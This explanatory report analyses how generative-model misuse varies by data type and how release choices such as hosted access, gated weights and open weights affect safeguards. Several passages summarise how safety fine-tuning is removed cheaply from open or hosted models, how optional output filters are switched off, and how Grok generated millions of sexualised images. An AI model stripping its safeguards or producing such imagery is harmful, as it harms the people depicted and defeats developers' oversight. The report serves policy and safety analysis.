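# Misuse Risks and Release Safeguards for Generative Models, by Type of Data

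## Generative models, misuse and release

A generative model is a computer program that learns the patterns in a collection of data and produces new examples of the same kind, such as text, images, speech or protein sequences. Some people use these models to do harm, and developers can take precautions when they release one. In Question 11 of its paper checklist, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) asks every author who submits a paper whether the paper describes "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release" of any data or models with "a high risk for misuse". It gives "pre-trained language models, image generators, or scraped datasets" as examples. Scraped datasets are collections that a program has gathered from websites.

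The examples NeurIPS chose imply that the risk depends on the type of data, and authors read the list the same way. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a study of small networks that learn modular arithmetic, answers "N/A" (not applicable), explaining that it releases nothing on the list. Sound is not on the list, but Liu, Su and Shlizerman (2024) answered yes in *Tell What You Hear From What You See* for a model that generates audio to fit a silent video. Authors who work with biological sequences or time series also have to judge the risk without an example to guide them.

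An author who answers yes should point to the part of the paper that supports the answer. NeurIPS publishes the completed checklist with the final paper. In the guidelines under the question, NeurIPS expects developers of high-risk models to provide "necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use". It suggests requiring users to follow usage guidelines, restricting access to the model, or adding safety filters. Authors who release scraped datasets should explain how they avoided releasing "unsafe images", which leaves out unsafe text and recordings of people's voices. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide and that many papers need none, but it asks authors for a "best faith effort".

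The NeurIPS checklist requires little more than disclosure. A paper is rejected without review if the checklist is missing, but an answer of "no" or "N/A" is not generally a reason for rejection, and reviewers treat the checklist as one factor among several. Even a "yes" can have little support. Liu and colleagues justified theirs by saying that they discuss the need for safeguards and propose precautions, which is less than putting safeguards in place. Under a different question, they do mention a restriction on access. Until a planned public release, other researchers could request the code and synthetic training data for limited use. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) supports its "yes" with one sentence that refers the reader to an appendix.

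The question is also fairly new. NeurIPS (2022) had no separate item on safeguards and mentioned "gated release of models" only as one possible remedy for negative effects on society. The NeurIPS code of ethics, which informs the checklist, now gives much the same instruction as the guidelines, with the example of a code of conduct that users must accept before they get the model.

### What a generative model learns

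Most current generative models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. During training, the network processes an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. These strengths are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, gives the example of a model that has seen enough romantic English poetry to write new poems in that style. Its weights contain what it has learned about metre and vocabulary. Anyone with the weights, fairly ordinary software and a suitable computer can run the model without the training data.

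Generative models differ in how they produce an output. Autoregressive models, which include most chatbots, predict each new word fragment from the fragments before it. Developers train diffusion models, which are common in image generation, by adding noise to examples little by little and teaching the model to reverse each step. The model can then start from pure noise and refine it into a new picture (Na, Park and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). Some models fit neither description, such as the audio generator of Liu and colleagues, which begins with every piece of the sound hidden and fills in many pieces at a time.

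### Misuse, safeguards and release

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues call it malicious use and distinguish it from malfunction, in which a system fails to do what its developer or user intended. Someone who asks an image generator for a nude picture of a colleague is misusing it, whereas a generator that returns a nude picture to someone who asked for a beach scene has malfunctioned. The same filter might catch both pictures, but only the person who asked for the nude picture has a reason to reword the request and try again.

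Bengio and colleagues define a safeguard as a protective measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, but their list of safeguards also includes watermarks, which are hidden signals in an output that software can later detect. A watermark helps people find out where a fake photograph came from, but does not stop anyone from making one. Defining a safeguard as any measure that makes misuse harder, rarer or easier to trace would fit their list better.

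Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. It changes the weights and usually costs far less than the original training, which for a leading model takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Developers use fine-tuning to make models refuse harmful requests, but other people can use it to make the same models comply if they have the weights or the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

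The way a developer releases a model determines who has the weights. Under hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and people use it through a website or a programming interface. With open weights, anyone can download the learned parameters, run them and alter them. Other arrangements range from complete secrecy to publishing the training data and code along with the weights. Developers have good reasons to open the weights, since outside researchers can then examine the model closely, and users can adapt it to a neglected language or keep sensitive data on their own machines.

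Many people judge whether a release is acceptable by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a new image generator is no better at faking a face than several that are already free to download, its marginal risk is small, however much harm people do with such tools in total. But Bengio and colleagues point out that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

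### Four points at which a safeguard can act

To limit misuse, a developer can intervene in the training data, the model itself, who gets access, and what happens when someone uses the model. FLUX.2, a family of image generators that Black Forest Labs (2025) launched in November 2025, is a convenient example because it includes both a version that customers use on the company's servers, FLUX.2 [pro], and one with open weights, FLUX.2 [dev]. FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 billion weights and generates, edits and combines pictures according to written instructions. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the model's download page, lists the company's precautions, which concentrate on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

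**Training data.** Before training, the company removed several categories of nude and pornographic material and, with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit that works against online abuse, known images of child abuse. The filtering went beyond illegal images because, as Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) explains, a user can sometimes combine features that are lawful on their own into an unlawful image. A model trained without illegal images may therefore still be able to produce them.

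After the main training, the company fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts and try to prevent both written requests and uploaded photographs from producing abusive imagery. Outside testers examined successive versions, and the company used their findings in further rounds of fine-tuning. Unlearning, a group of techniques for suppressing an ability that a model has already acquired, also acts on the model at this stage.

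**Access.** To download FLUX.2 [dev], users must log in to Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. They must also agree to share contact details, accept a non-commercial licence and acknowledge an acceptable use policy. The licence requires anyone who runs the model to use filters or review the pictures by hand, and Black Forest Labs says it may approach known deployers at random to check. The company has more direct control over the hosted version, where it can ban customers who repeatedly break the rules.

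**Outputs.** In the hosted version, filters check the written request, any uploaded images and the finished picture. Each filter is typically a classifier, a separate model that judges whether a request or an output is allowed. Some are the company's own, and others come from suppliers such as Microsoft. Business customers can adjust those for categories such as gore, where a film studio and a children's app have different needs. The hosted version also attaches signed metadata to each picture to show that it came from the model, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The FLUX.2 [dev] download includes filters and code that can put a watermark in the pixels.

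### Which safeguards survive when the weights are public

When a model runs on the company's own servers, all of these measures operate together, and if one fails, the company can fix it for every user at once. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer who has released a model's weights can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release.

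Filtering the training data is the safeguard that remains most effective after a model's weights are released. The model has not learned from the material that the developer removed, so a person who downloads the weights has no safeguard to disable. That person would have to collect suitable examples and train the model on them. Filtering does not protect against harmful material that the filter misses or against what the model can infer from the remaining data.

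Safety fine-tuning is also built into the released weights, but it is less secure. The model may still contain what the fine-tuning suppressed, and more fine-tuning can bring it back. Black Forest Labs expects reversing the safety tuning to take more expertise, data and computing power with FLUX.2 than with other models, but acknowledges that its evaluation could not directly measure how well the model resists such changes.

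Access controls apply to the first download. After that, a user can pass the files to someone who has never seen the licence. At one point the Hugging Face page for FLUX.2 [dev] showed about 223,000 downloads in a month, 19 fine-tuned versions and 16 adapters, which are small add-on files that specialise a model. Random checks on known deployers are unlikely to reach many of these copies. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, which makes it harder for casual users to get, but it cannot delete copies already stored elsewhere. The licence still has legal force against anyone the developer can identify.

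Filters and marks on outputs fare worst, at least technically. In FLUX.2 [dev] they are separate software that runs alongside the model, and the person who runs the model decides whether to use them. The company can enforce them on its own servers, but elsewhere it must rely on a contract that requires them. A business with a reputation to protect will probably honour that contract. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, so some private users will leave the filters on too, but the concern is about users who have both.

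The NeurIPS guidelines for the question on safeguards have a gap. The measures they suggest for high-risk models (usage guidelines, restrictions on access, safety filters) all act on access or outputs, which developers control least once the weights are public. The guidelines do not mention filtering a model's training data or altering the model itself. A research group can truthfully answer yes to the question if it posts its weights online with a licence and an optional filter.

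## How the type of data shapes misuse

The type of data a model produces, called its modality, determines what a filter has to check. A filter on an image generator can usually recognise a nude picture, but a filter on a text model is less reliable at spotting a fraudulent invoice, because an honest invoice looks the same. Modality also affects how an output leads to harm and how many people have a chance to intervene first.

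### From output to harm

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, classifies misuse partly by whether the output depicts or imitates a real person. Under its definitions, making automated calls in a copy of President Biden's voice is impersonation, because the calls are made in his name. Altering a photograph of detained protesters so that they appear to smile is appropriating their likeness. Running social media accounts for people who do not exist is sockpuppeting.

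A developer can ask for proof that a real person agreed to the use of their face or voice, but many harmful outputs don't show a particular person. In one case that *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists from a public database, scammers reportedly used a generated image of a Florida couple's missing puppy to ask the couple for a vet's fee.

Outputs also differ in whom they must deceive. A relative on the phone may believe a rough imitation if the call is frightening enough. The computer scientist Siwei Lyu, in an article on the University at Buffalo website (2026), judges that fakes now reliably fool non-experts on low-resolution video calls. Other fakes must deceive an institution. In November 2026, the incident monitor of the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) listed an attempt to defraud the municipality of Naples with a generated bank transfer.

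Fraudsters also use deepfakes (synthetic or altered pictures, video or recordings that pass for real) to get past automated identity checks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, attributes 11.9 percent of deepfake fraud in 2025 to generated documents and other media that people submitted as genuine. Misuse of a generated protein sequence depends on whether a laboratory can make the molecule and whether it works, rather than on convincing anyone that it is genuine.

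A sexual image of a real person is itself the harm, or nearly so. Marchal and colleagues gave such imagery its own categories partly because developers generally forbid it regardless of how anyone uses it. A biological design does no harm until someone obtains materials, makes the thing, gets it to work and releases it, and a supplier or colleague may notice along the way. Most fraudulent text and speech falls in between, since the victim has to believe it and then send the money. When many steps remain between the output and the harm, banks, laboratories and platforms can help the developer prevent it. Nobody else can do much to make up for a failure of the developer's safeguards if the output is itself the harm.

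A model needs material about a person to imitate them, but often very little. Ahmed (2026), in *The Deepfake Watchlist*, says a convincing copy of a voice requires at least three seconds of speech, and describes an app that makes sexual deepfakes from one photograph. Ahmed runs Resemble AI, which sells speech generation and deepfake detection, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But even if the true minimum were thirty seconds, most people with a social media account would have enough speech online. Imitating someone in a written message may require only their name and job title. Recordings of a person's heartbeat or household electricity use are harder to find.

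The last property is whether a human or automated screener can judge an output from its content alone. An image of child sexual abuse is unacceptable regardless of who asked for it. To judge an intimate picture of an adult, the screener needs to know whether the person exists and gave consent. Ahmed also describes an investment scam that used real video of Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and replaced only the sound, so a screener who examined his face would find no signs of fakery.

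The table applies these five questions to six types of data. It describes typical misuse, and there are exceptions in every row.

| Type of data | Does it imitate a real person? | Who must accept it? | What must happen before harm? | How much material about the victim? | Can a screener judge it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Sometimes, by name and style | A reader | Someone believes it or acts on it | Little or none | Rarely, except for plainly dangerous instructions |
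| Image | Often | A viewer; for documents, an institution or automated check | Nothing more for sexual imagery; acceptance for forgeries | One photograph can be enough | Yes for child abuse imagery; otherwise consent or outside facts matter |
| Video | Often | A viewer, or the other people on a live call | As for images | Photographs or footage, often with a voice sample | As for images, but with little time if the video is live |
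| Speech | Usually, in fraud | A listener, or a voice check | The listener acts on it | Seconds of recording | Rarely, since the words may be ordinary |
| Biological sequences | No | A laboratory, and the molecule must work | Production, testing and release | None | Partly, by comparison with known dangerous sequences |
| Time series | Sometimes, as with a heartbeat | An automated monitor or an analyst | Someone or some system acts on false readings | Past recordings, often private | Rarely, since false readings can look normal |

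The same image generator can produce a fake passport and a sexual deepfake, but these are very different kinds of misuse. A fake passport is useless unless an official or a program accepts it, and a bank can check its number against other records. No such check protects the person shown in a sexual deepfake. Developers therefore have to consider what people are likely to make with a model as well as the medium it produces.

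### One fraud by message, phone and video

Suppose a fraudster poses as a company's finance director and asks an employee to pay a false invoice.

A fraudster who impersonates a finance director by message needs the director's name and perhaps some idea of how people at the company write. The text model produces a polite request to pay a supplier. Finance directors send such requests every day, so a filter that checks only the text can't reliably distinguish the fraudulent ones. The developer of a hosted model has a better chance if it monitors each customer's activity over time, since few honest customers write to hundreds of companies as their finance director. The employee who receives the request knows things the developer can't, such as whether the company has ever dealt with this supplier.

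To impersonate the director by phone, the fraudster also needs a recording of the director's voice. The developer of a speech model can therefore demand evidence that the speaker agreed to have their voice copied. Text models have no equivalent check, because writing a polite email doesn't require the director's permission. The script for the call is still ordinary, so a text filter will probably let it through.

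The fake is also hard to detect during the call. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) explains that telephone lines distort the traces detectors rely on, and that a warning has to arrive before the call ends. The paper also calls for detectors to compare the caller's voice with recordings of the person the caller claims to be. Many synthetic voices are legitimate, and the employee mainly needs to know whether the caller is the director.

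A fraudster who uses **video** has to imitate a face and a voice together, usually live. That takes more material and more tools, and each tool's developer could refuse to help. But an employee who doubted the message may trust a familiar face. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup authorised a transfer of $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic, according to Raza.

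Real frauds often mix the three types of data. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, describes a failed attempt to impersonate Mark Read, then chief executive of the advertising group WPP. The scammers reportedly combined a fake WhatsApp account, a cloned voice and YouTube footage in a Microsoft Teams meeting. Each company whose product they used would have seen only part of the fraud, and that part might not have looked criminal. An employee who hangs up and calls the director on a known number can defeat all three versions of the fraud without having to spot a fake.

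### Incidents by medium

Marchal and colleagues collected 191 cases of misuse from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used the models' existing capabilities rather than attacking the models. The researchers also recorded which media each tactic involved. Impersonation was linked to a medium 56 times, and 49 of those links were to audio or video. Sexual imagery of adults was almost entirely image and video (22 of 24), while text was the most common medium for producing and spreading content in bulk (24 of 44). These figures are now dated, because video generation in particular has improved a great deal since early 2024.

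*Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*, published by Tom's Guide in August 2026, covers Resemble AI's *2026 Midyear Deepfake Threat Report*, which draws on 1,760 news reports from the first half of the year. The Tom's Guide headline said that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, "was linked to most of them", but the figure behind this claim, 87 percent, is a share of files, not attacks. According to the Riverfront Times, it includes only files that researchers could trace to a particular tool, and the total was about 3.46 million synthetic files. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year, which would be enough to produce the 87 percent. Only about one in six of the attacks involved sexual imagery of adults or children.

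Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database*, where the company publishes its running count, had about 2,400 incidents in September 2026. Another detection company, identifAI, counted more than 10,000 between January 2020 and March 2026, as Williams (2026), in *Deepfake report finds US & X lead global incidents*, reported; Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* adds its figure for text. The shares by medium differ widely:

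| Medium | Marchal and colleagues, 2023–24 | Resemble AI, to September 2026 | identifAI, 2020–26, from Williams and Digiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 33% | 36% | 17.4% |
| Text | 30% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Audio | 20% | 19% | 10.5% |
| Video | 17% | 39% | 45.6% |
| Mixed or unknown | none | 1% | 25.2% |

These figures are not evidence that criminals have given up on text, because Marchal and colleagues included junk websites, generated books and mass emails, whereas the two companies mainly looked for deepfakes, which are seldom text. The companies' focus on deepfakes also raises the share of video, although better video generators probably account for some of the increase.

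How people misuse each medium is more informative. According to *Deepfake Threat Report*, a trade-press summary of Resemble AI's data for 2025, 46 percent of audio deepfakes were meant for financial fraud, 51 percent of video deepfakes were meant to damage reputations, and 43 percent of image deepfakes were sexual imagery of adults or children. This fits the table of properties fairly well, since a voice is enough to make an urgent request for money and a single picture is enough to humiliate someone.

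### What the counts leave out

Even the same company's totals depend on its counting rules. Resemble AI's *Q3 Deepfake Detection Report* (2025) gave 2,031 verified incidents for three months, but *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026), also from Resemble AI, gave only 1,567 for the whole year. The annual figure counts only unique incidents, out of 3,253 reported, so the quarterly figure probably included many duplicates. The annual report's financial figures are less reliable, since it puts total fraud losses at $1.28 billion but its separate figures for corporate and consumer fraud add up to more than $1.4 billion.

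Press coverage is a larger problem. Of the unique incidents in 2025, 81 percent appeared in only one outlet each, so the count nearly missed many of them. Companies have reason to keep quiet about fraud, and Resemble AI notes that such cases often come out only through an insider. identifAI counted only incidents with English-language reporting or explicit mentions on social media, which helps explain why 46.9 percent of the incidents it counted were in the United States. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026), which assembled 1,126 incidents involving generative AI, also found most of them in the United States and attributes the uneven spread partly to media coverage and reporting practices.

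After noticing reports of fake media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched backwards through the local press, which produced a cluster of Kosovo incidents in the database. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often incidents occur.

Some harms are also easier to report than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related AI incidents, notes that incident collections capture sudden events better than harms that build up over time. A fake video of a celebrity is newsworthy, but a well-written phishing email looks like any other, and the victim may never learn that a model wrote it. Incident counts therefore probably understate text misuse most. They also miss a lot of sexual imagery. The IWF, a British hotline, assessed 8,029 generated images and videos in 2025, according to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual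 Abuse* (2026), few of which would have made the news.

Biological sequences and time series do not appear in these counts, but their absence is weak evidence about the risk. Marchal and colleagues defined generative AI as models of text, audio, code, images and video, which excluded biological cases, and the deepfake companies do not look for forged sensor readings.

### Uneven research and the role of distribution

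Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, argue that different modalities need different approaches to monitoring and safeguarding, and that some are more prone to certain attacks, as images are to sexual abuse. If they are right, a safeguard that works for images needs new evidence before anyone relies on it for speech or proteins. Such evidence is scarce. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) found direct evidence for measures against misuse, privacy leaks and bias mostly in text-to-image generation, with one example from music. It treats their transfer to other outputs as a hypothesis still to be tested.

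Research on detection also concentrates on a few threats. Raza classified 438 papers from 2017 to 2025, of which 389 addressed a specific threat. Of those 389, 71 percent covered face swaps and talking-head videos of public figures. Another 28.5 percent covered audio, nearly always recordings that a detector could analyse afterwards. One paper focused on intimate imagery that people make of classmates or acquaintances, and none focused on live deepfakes. Both counts are probably somewhat low, because Raza's search terms picked up little from conferences on security and human–computer interaction. Raza attributes the imbalance partly to researchers being able to share videos of politicians freely, but not intimate images of private people.

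One objection to focusing on the medium is that distribution matters more. Solaiman and colleagues themselves write that AI-generated disinformation "is only as impactful as its distribution". Ahmed reports some supporting evidence from Taiwan, where investment scam advertisements fell by 96 percent after the government required platforms to verify the identity of financial advertisers. The figure does not show how much less money people lost, and some scammers may have moved elsewhere, but the rule applied whether an advertisement used text, a cloned voice or a fake video.

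The way images were distributed also contributed much to the Grok episode. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users sent requests to Grok's account on the social network X, and Grok shared the results publicly. Each picture would have had a smaller audience if it had come from an equally capable image generator with no public account. The way models are distributed matters too. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a few open-weight models. Variants of these models spread largely through a few websites, so those websites could make them harder to get.

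The objection is strongest for propaganda and advertising, which need an audience. A cloned voice on the phone needs only one listener, and a dangerous biological design needs no audience. A fake nude can harm the person it depicts even if it only reaches a group chat of ten classmates. When deepfakes of students and others spread through more than 500 South Korean schools in 2024, people shared them mainly on the kind of messaging service that outsiders cannot easily monitor. Raza therefore wants more work on detection that runs on people's own devices and keeps their pictures private.

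## Ways of releasing a model, from staged release to open weights

Solaiman (2023) studied systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options for release in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. A fully closed system stays inside the organisation that built it. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps. With hosted access, people use the model through a website or app, while a programming interface lets them connect it to their own software. A downloadable system comes with its weights, and a fully open one with its training data and code as well. As a system becomes more open, outsiders can study it more thoroughly and the developer has less control over misuse.

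Staged release usually moves a model along this gradient, since most staged models end up downloadable. Gating, or restricting access to people who meet some condition, is a separate choice, and developers can gate either a website or a download.

Toby Shevlane's idea of structured access concerns the middle of the gradient. As Toh and Jain (2026) describe it in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the developer keeps the model and provides its capabilities through a controlled interface, and so can still enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Solaiman thinks a programming interface suits this approach because researchers can do real work through it while the developer keeps track of them.

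### What the developer can see, change and withdraw

| Release option | What the developer can see | What the developer can change | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | All use, since only staff have the model | Everything | Everything |
| Vetted testers | All use through an interface; little if testers hold the weights | Everything, except copies that testers hold | Access through the interface |
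| Hosted access | Requests and outputs, by account | The model, filters and limits, for all users at once | Any account, or the whole service |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus the customer's training examples | The same, plus which training jobs to accept | The same, plus any customised model |
| Gated weights | Who first downloaded them | Future versions | Future downloads from the official page |
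| Open weights | Download counts and any altered versions that people publish | Future versions | The official page |
| Weights with data and code | The same as for open weights | Future versions | The official page |

A developer who releases nothing keeps full control of the model unless someone steals it, but outsiders have to rely on the developer's claims about what it can do. Solaiman notes that companies with closed image generators have sometimes shown only hand-picked pictures, such as images of animals or human silhouettes. Developers can let vetted testers check more, and they also give vetted specialists access to some security and biology capabilities.

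Hosted access also allows rate limits, which cap how much one user can generate in a given time. These limits slow down anyone trying to produce spam or abusive images in bulk.

Hosted fine-tuning is riskier. Toh and Jain cite Zhan and colleagues, who used a closed model's own fine-tuning service to remove its safety training. Toh and Jain argue that a developer can detect such an attack and revoke access. But Qi and colleagues, whom they also cite, found that even harmless examples can weaken safety training, so reading the customer's training examples may not be enough, and the developer would have to test the customised model as well.

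Once the weights are public, people can retrain the model, merge it with others or compress it to run on cheaper machines, then upload the result for someone else to alter again. Toh and Jain cite Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. The developer's safety tests cover only the original model. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) reports 180 to 210 new models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family each day, far more than anyone is likely to test. Some developers release a model without one of its components, as several have done with the voice encoder of a speech model.

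Publishing the training data and code as well gives up little further control. Outsiders can then check what the developer filtered out, although anyone with enough computing power could also repeat the training without the filter. Few prominent developers go this far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full account of training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists some models that do come with data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2.

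### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI staged the release so that it had time to study the risks at each size and researchers and the public had time to adapt.

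OpenAI gave outside partners early access to the larger versions, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University found that each increase in size did less to help the text pass as human, which made the largest version less alarming. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use the model. In May, OpenAI published sample outputs from all four versions so that others could train detectors before the larger models came out.

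Meanwhile, OpenAI watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone had written code to do it. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about the technology. OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage of its announcement. It acknowledged that this monitoring would probably miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

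Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 and of making its results harder for other researchers to check. A group at Brown University trained and published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. OpenAI came to accept that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated people could reproduce the model from what OpenAI had already described.

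GPT-2's staged release is weak evidence that staging prevents harm. If few people wanted to use the model for fraud or propaganda, releasing it all at once would have looked equally safe. Staging did produce useful information, though, and OpenAI's partners studied the larger versions before the public got them.

The French company Mistral used a much shorter interval in October 2026. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company published the weights three weeks after previewing the model. In between, Mistral trained it further using customer feedback, which raised its score on a coding test from 28 to 41 percent, so the public received a more capable model than the one previewed. This reverses the order that made GPT-2's stages informative, though it may be good product development.

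### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and kept the model on its own servers. Users had to register with a verified email address and state what they intended to do. Filters blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, and another filter checked the finished pictures. OpenAI also had outsiders try to get around the safeguards, suspended suspicious accounts and updated the system as problems appeared. Researchers later got some explicit images past these measures, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* found no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of real people at scale.

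Stability AI also began with a hosted version of its model, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days. The company therefore lost whatever it might have learned before the planned release. The official open release, in August, came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images that anyone who downloaded the system could easily switch off.

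Within months of Stable Diffusion's release, people had formed communities to make sexual images of real people with it and share versions of the model specialised for that purpose. DreamBooth, a technique published that September, let users teach the model a person's face from three to five photographs. Others built simpler interfaces, and by September 2023, 34 services offering such images were attracting more than 24 million visitors a month. Reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Those reports also cover material such as grooming guides, and the totals do not show which models people used.

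DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion also differed in their training data. OpenAI had filtered explicit pictures out of DALL-E 2's data, while Stable Diffusion had learned from a web collection that contained many. A well-filtered open model might have caused less harm. Hosting a model does not guarantee safety. Grok produced millions of sexualised images even though xAI ran it on its own servers and could have blocked the requests. But hosting let OpenAI correct its mistakes after the launch, whereas Stability AI could not correct the copies that people had already downloaded.

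### Who can run an open model

Models with published weights still differ in how easy they are to use. Llama 3.1 405B, a text model from Meta with 405 billion weights, needs 405 gigabytes of memory just to load in compressed 8-bit form, which uses one byte per weight. An Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres use to run neural networks, has 80 gigabytes and costs about $25,000. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum at eight of these chips, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Running the uncompressed 16-bit version with the longest inputs takes twelve chips.

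Pocket TTS, a text-to-speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in January 2026, has only 100 million weights, about one four-thousandth as many. At two bytes each, they fit in 0.2 gigabytes. According to Kyutai's documentation, *Pocket TTS*, the model uses two cores of an ordinary processor and generates speech about six times faster than real time on a MacBook Air, so a one-minute message takes around ten seconds. It can also run in a web browser. Users who run it on their own machines can clone the voice in any recording, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*.

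The image generator FLUX.2 [dev] falls in between. Its 32 billion weights take up 32 gigabytes in 8-bit form, so they fit easily on a single H100.

As a rough guess, thousands of organisations own enough hardware for Llama 3.1 405B, while hundreds of millions of people own a computer that could run Pocket TTS. But the $200,000 overstates the barrier to the larger model. People can rent chips by the hour, so a job like Lermen and colleagues' can cost less than $200. Any company with the hardware can also host the model for customers who need only a browser. Smaller models also keep improving. Mozilla places the best model that fits on one server ten points below the top of a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on one chip 23 points below.

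Companies that rent out hardware or host models can notice misuse. A cloud provider knows who is paying for eight H100s, and a company that hosts a model can read requests, filter them and close accounts. Regulators who wanted to monitor the largest open models could start with those businesses. Kyutai's Pocket TTS runs entirely on the user's laptop, with no other company involved. Kyutai can count downloads, but it can't tell whether someone is using the model to make an audiobook or a fraudulent phone call.

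The number of weights matters more here than the type of data, since many text models also run on laptops. But the type of data affects how large a model must be to be useful for harm. OpenAI considered the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, safe enough to publish immediately. Pocket TTS, a speech model with slightly fewer weights, can copy a person's voice.

Small models also get the most downloads. theCUBE Research reports that, among models that state their size, those with fewer than one billion weights account for 83 percent of downloads and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1 percent. Many of the small models aren't generative. One of the most popular, with some 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, converts text into numbers for uses such as search. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how many people use small generative models, but they do show that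 people rarely download the largest models.

### Licences and gates

Many developers attach conditions to the weights they publish. A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, lists forbidden uses and makes the model's owner responsible for pursuing anyone who breaks the terms. Stable Diffusion had such a licence, as did BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,000 researchers. Solaiman notes that enforcement takes time and money and that nobody can fully monitor how people use a downloaded model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* calls usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for open weights. That is about right for a person who makes intimate images at home, but, as with FLUX.2 [dev], the owner can still pursue a business it can identify.

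Other models have no use restrictions to enforce. According to the Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence. The OSI's definition of open source rules out discrimination against "fields of endeavor", so an approved licence can't forbid particular uses. theCUBE Research finds that some other developers are adding conditions such as revenue thresholds, but these protect the developer's income and don't prevent misuse.

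Gating is the other common condition. Users must log in to Hugging Face and review Kyutai's conditions before downloading Pocket TTS, and FLUX.2 [dev] has a similar gate. This gives the developer a list of accounts and may deter some casual users, but it does not establish what anyone plans to do with the model. Stricter gates can also fail. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and someone posted the files publicly within about a week. Solaiman considers gated downloads technically unreliable because researchers share files and passwords within their circles, though she still counts the gate as a barrier.

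### What developers chose in 2026

The developers of the most capable text models offered them only as hosted services. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the index that Mozilla uses were closed and the next four were open. Open models were only months behind, however. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long they took to match earlier scores by proprietary models, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. Chinese developers therefore increasingly decide which safeguards open text models have.

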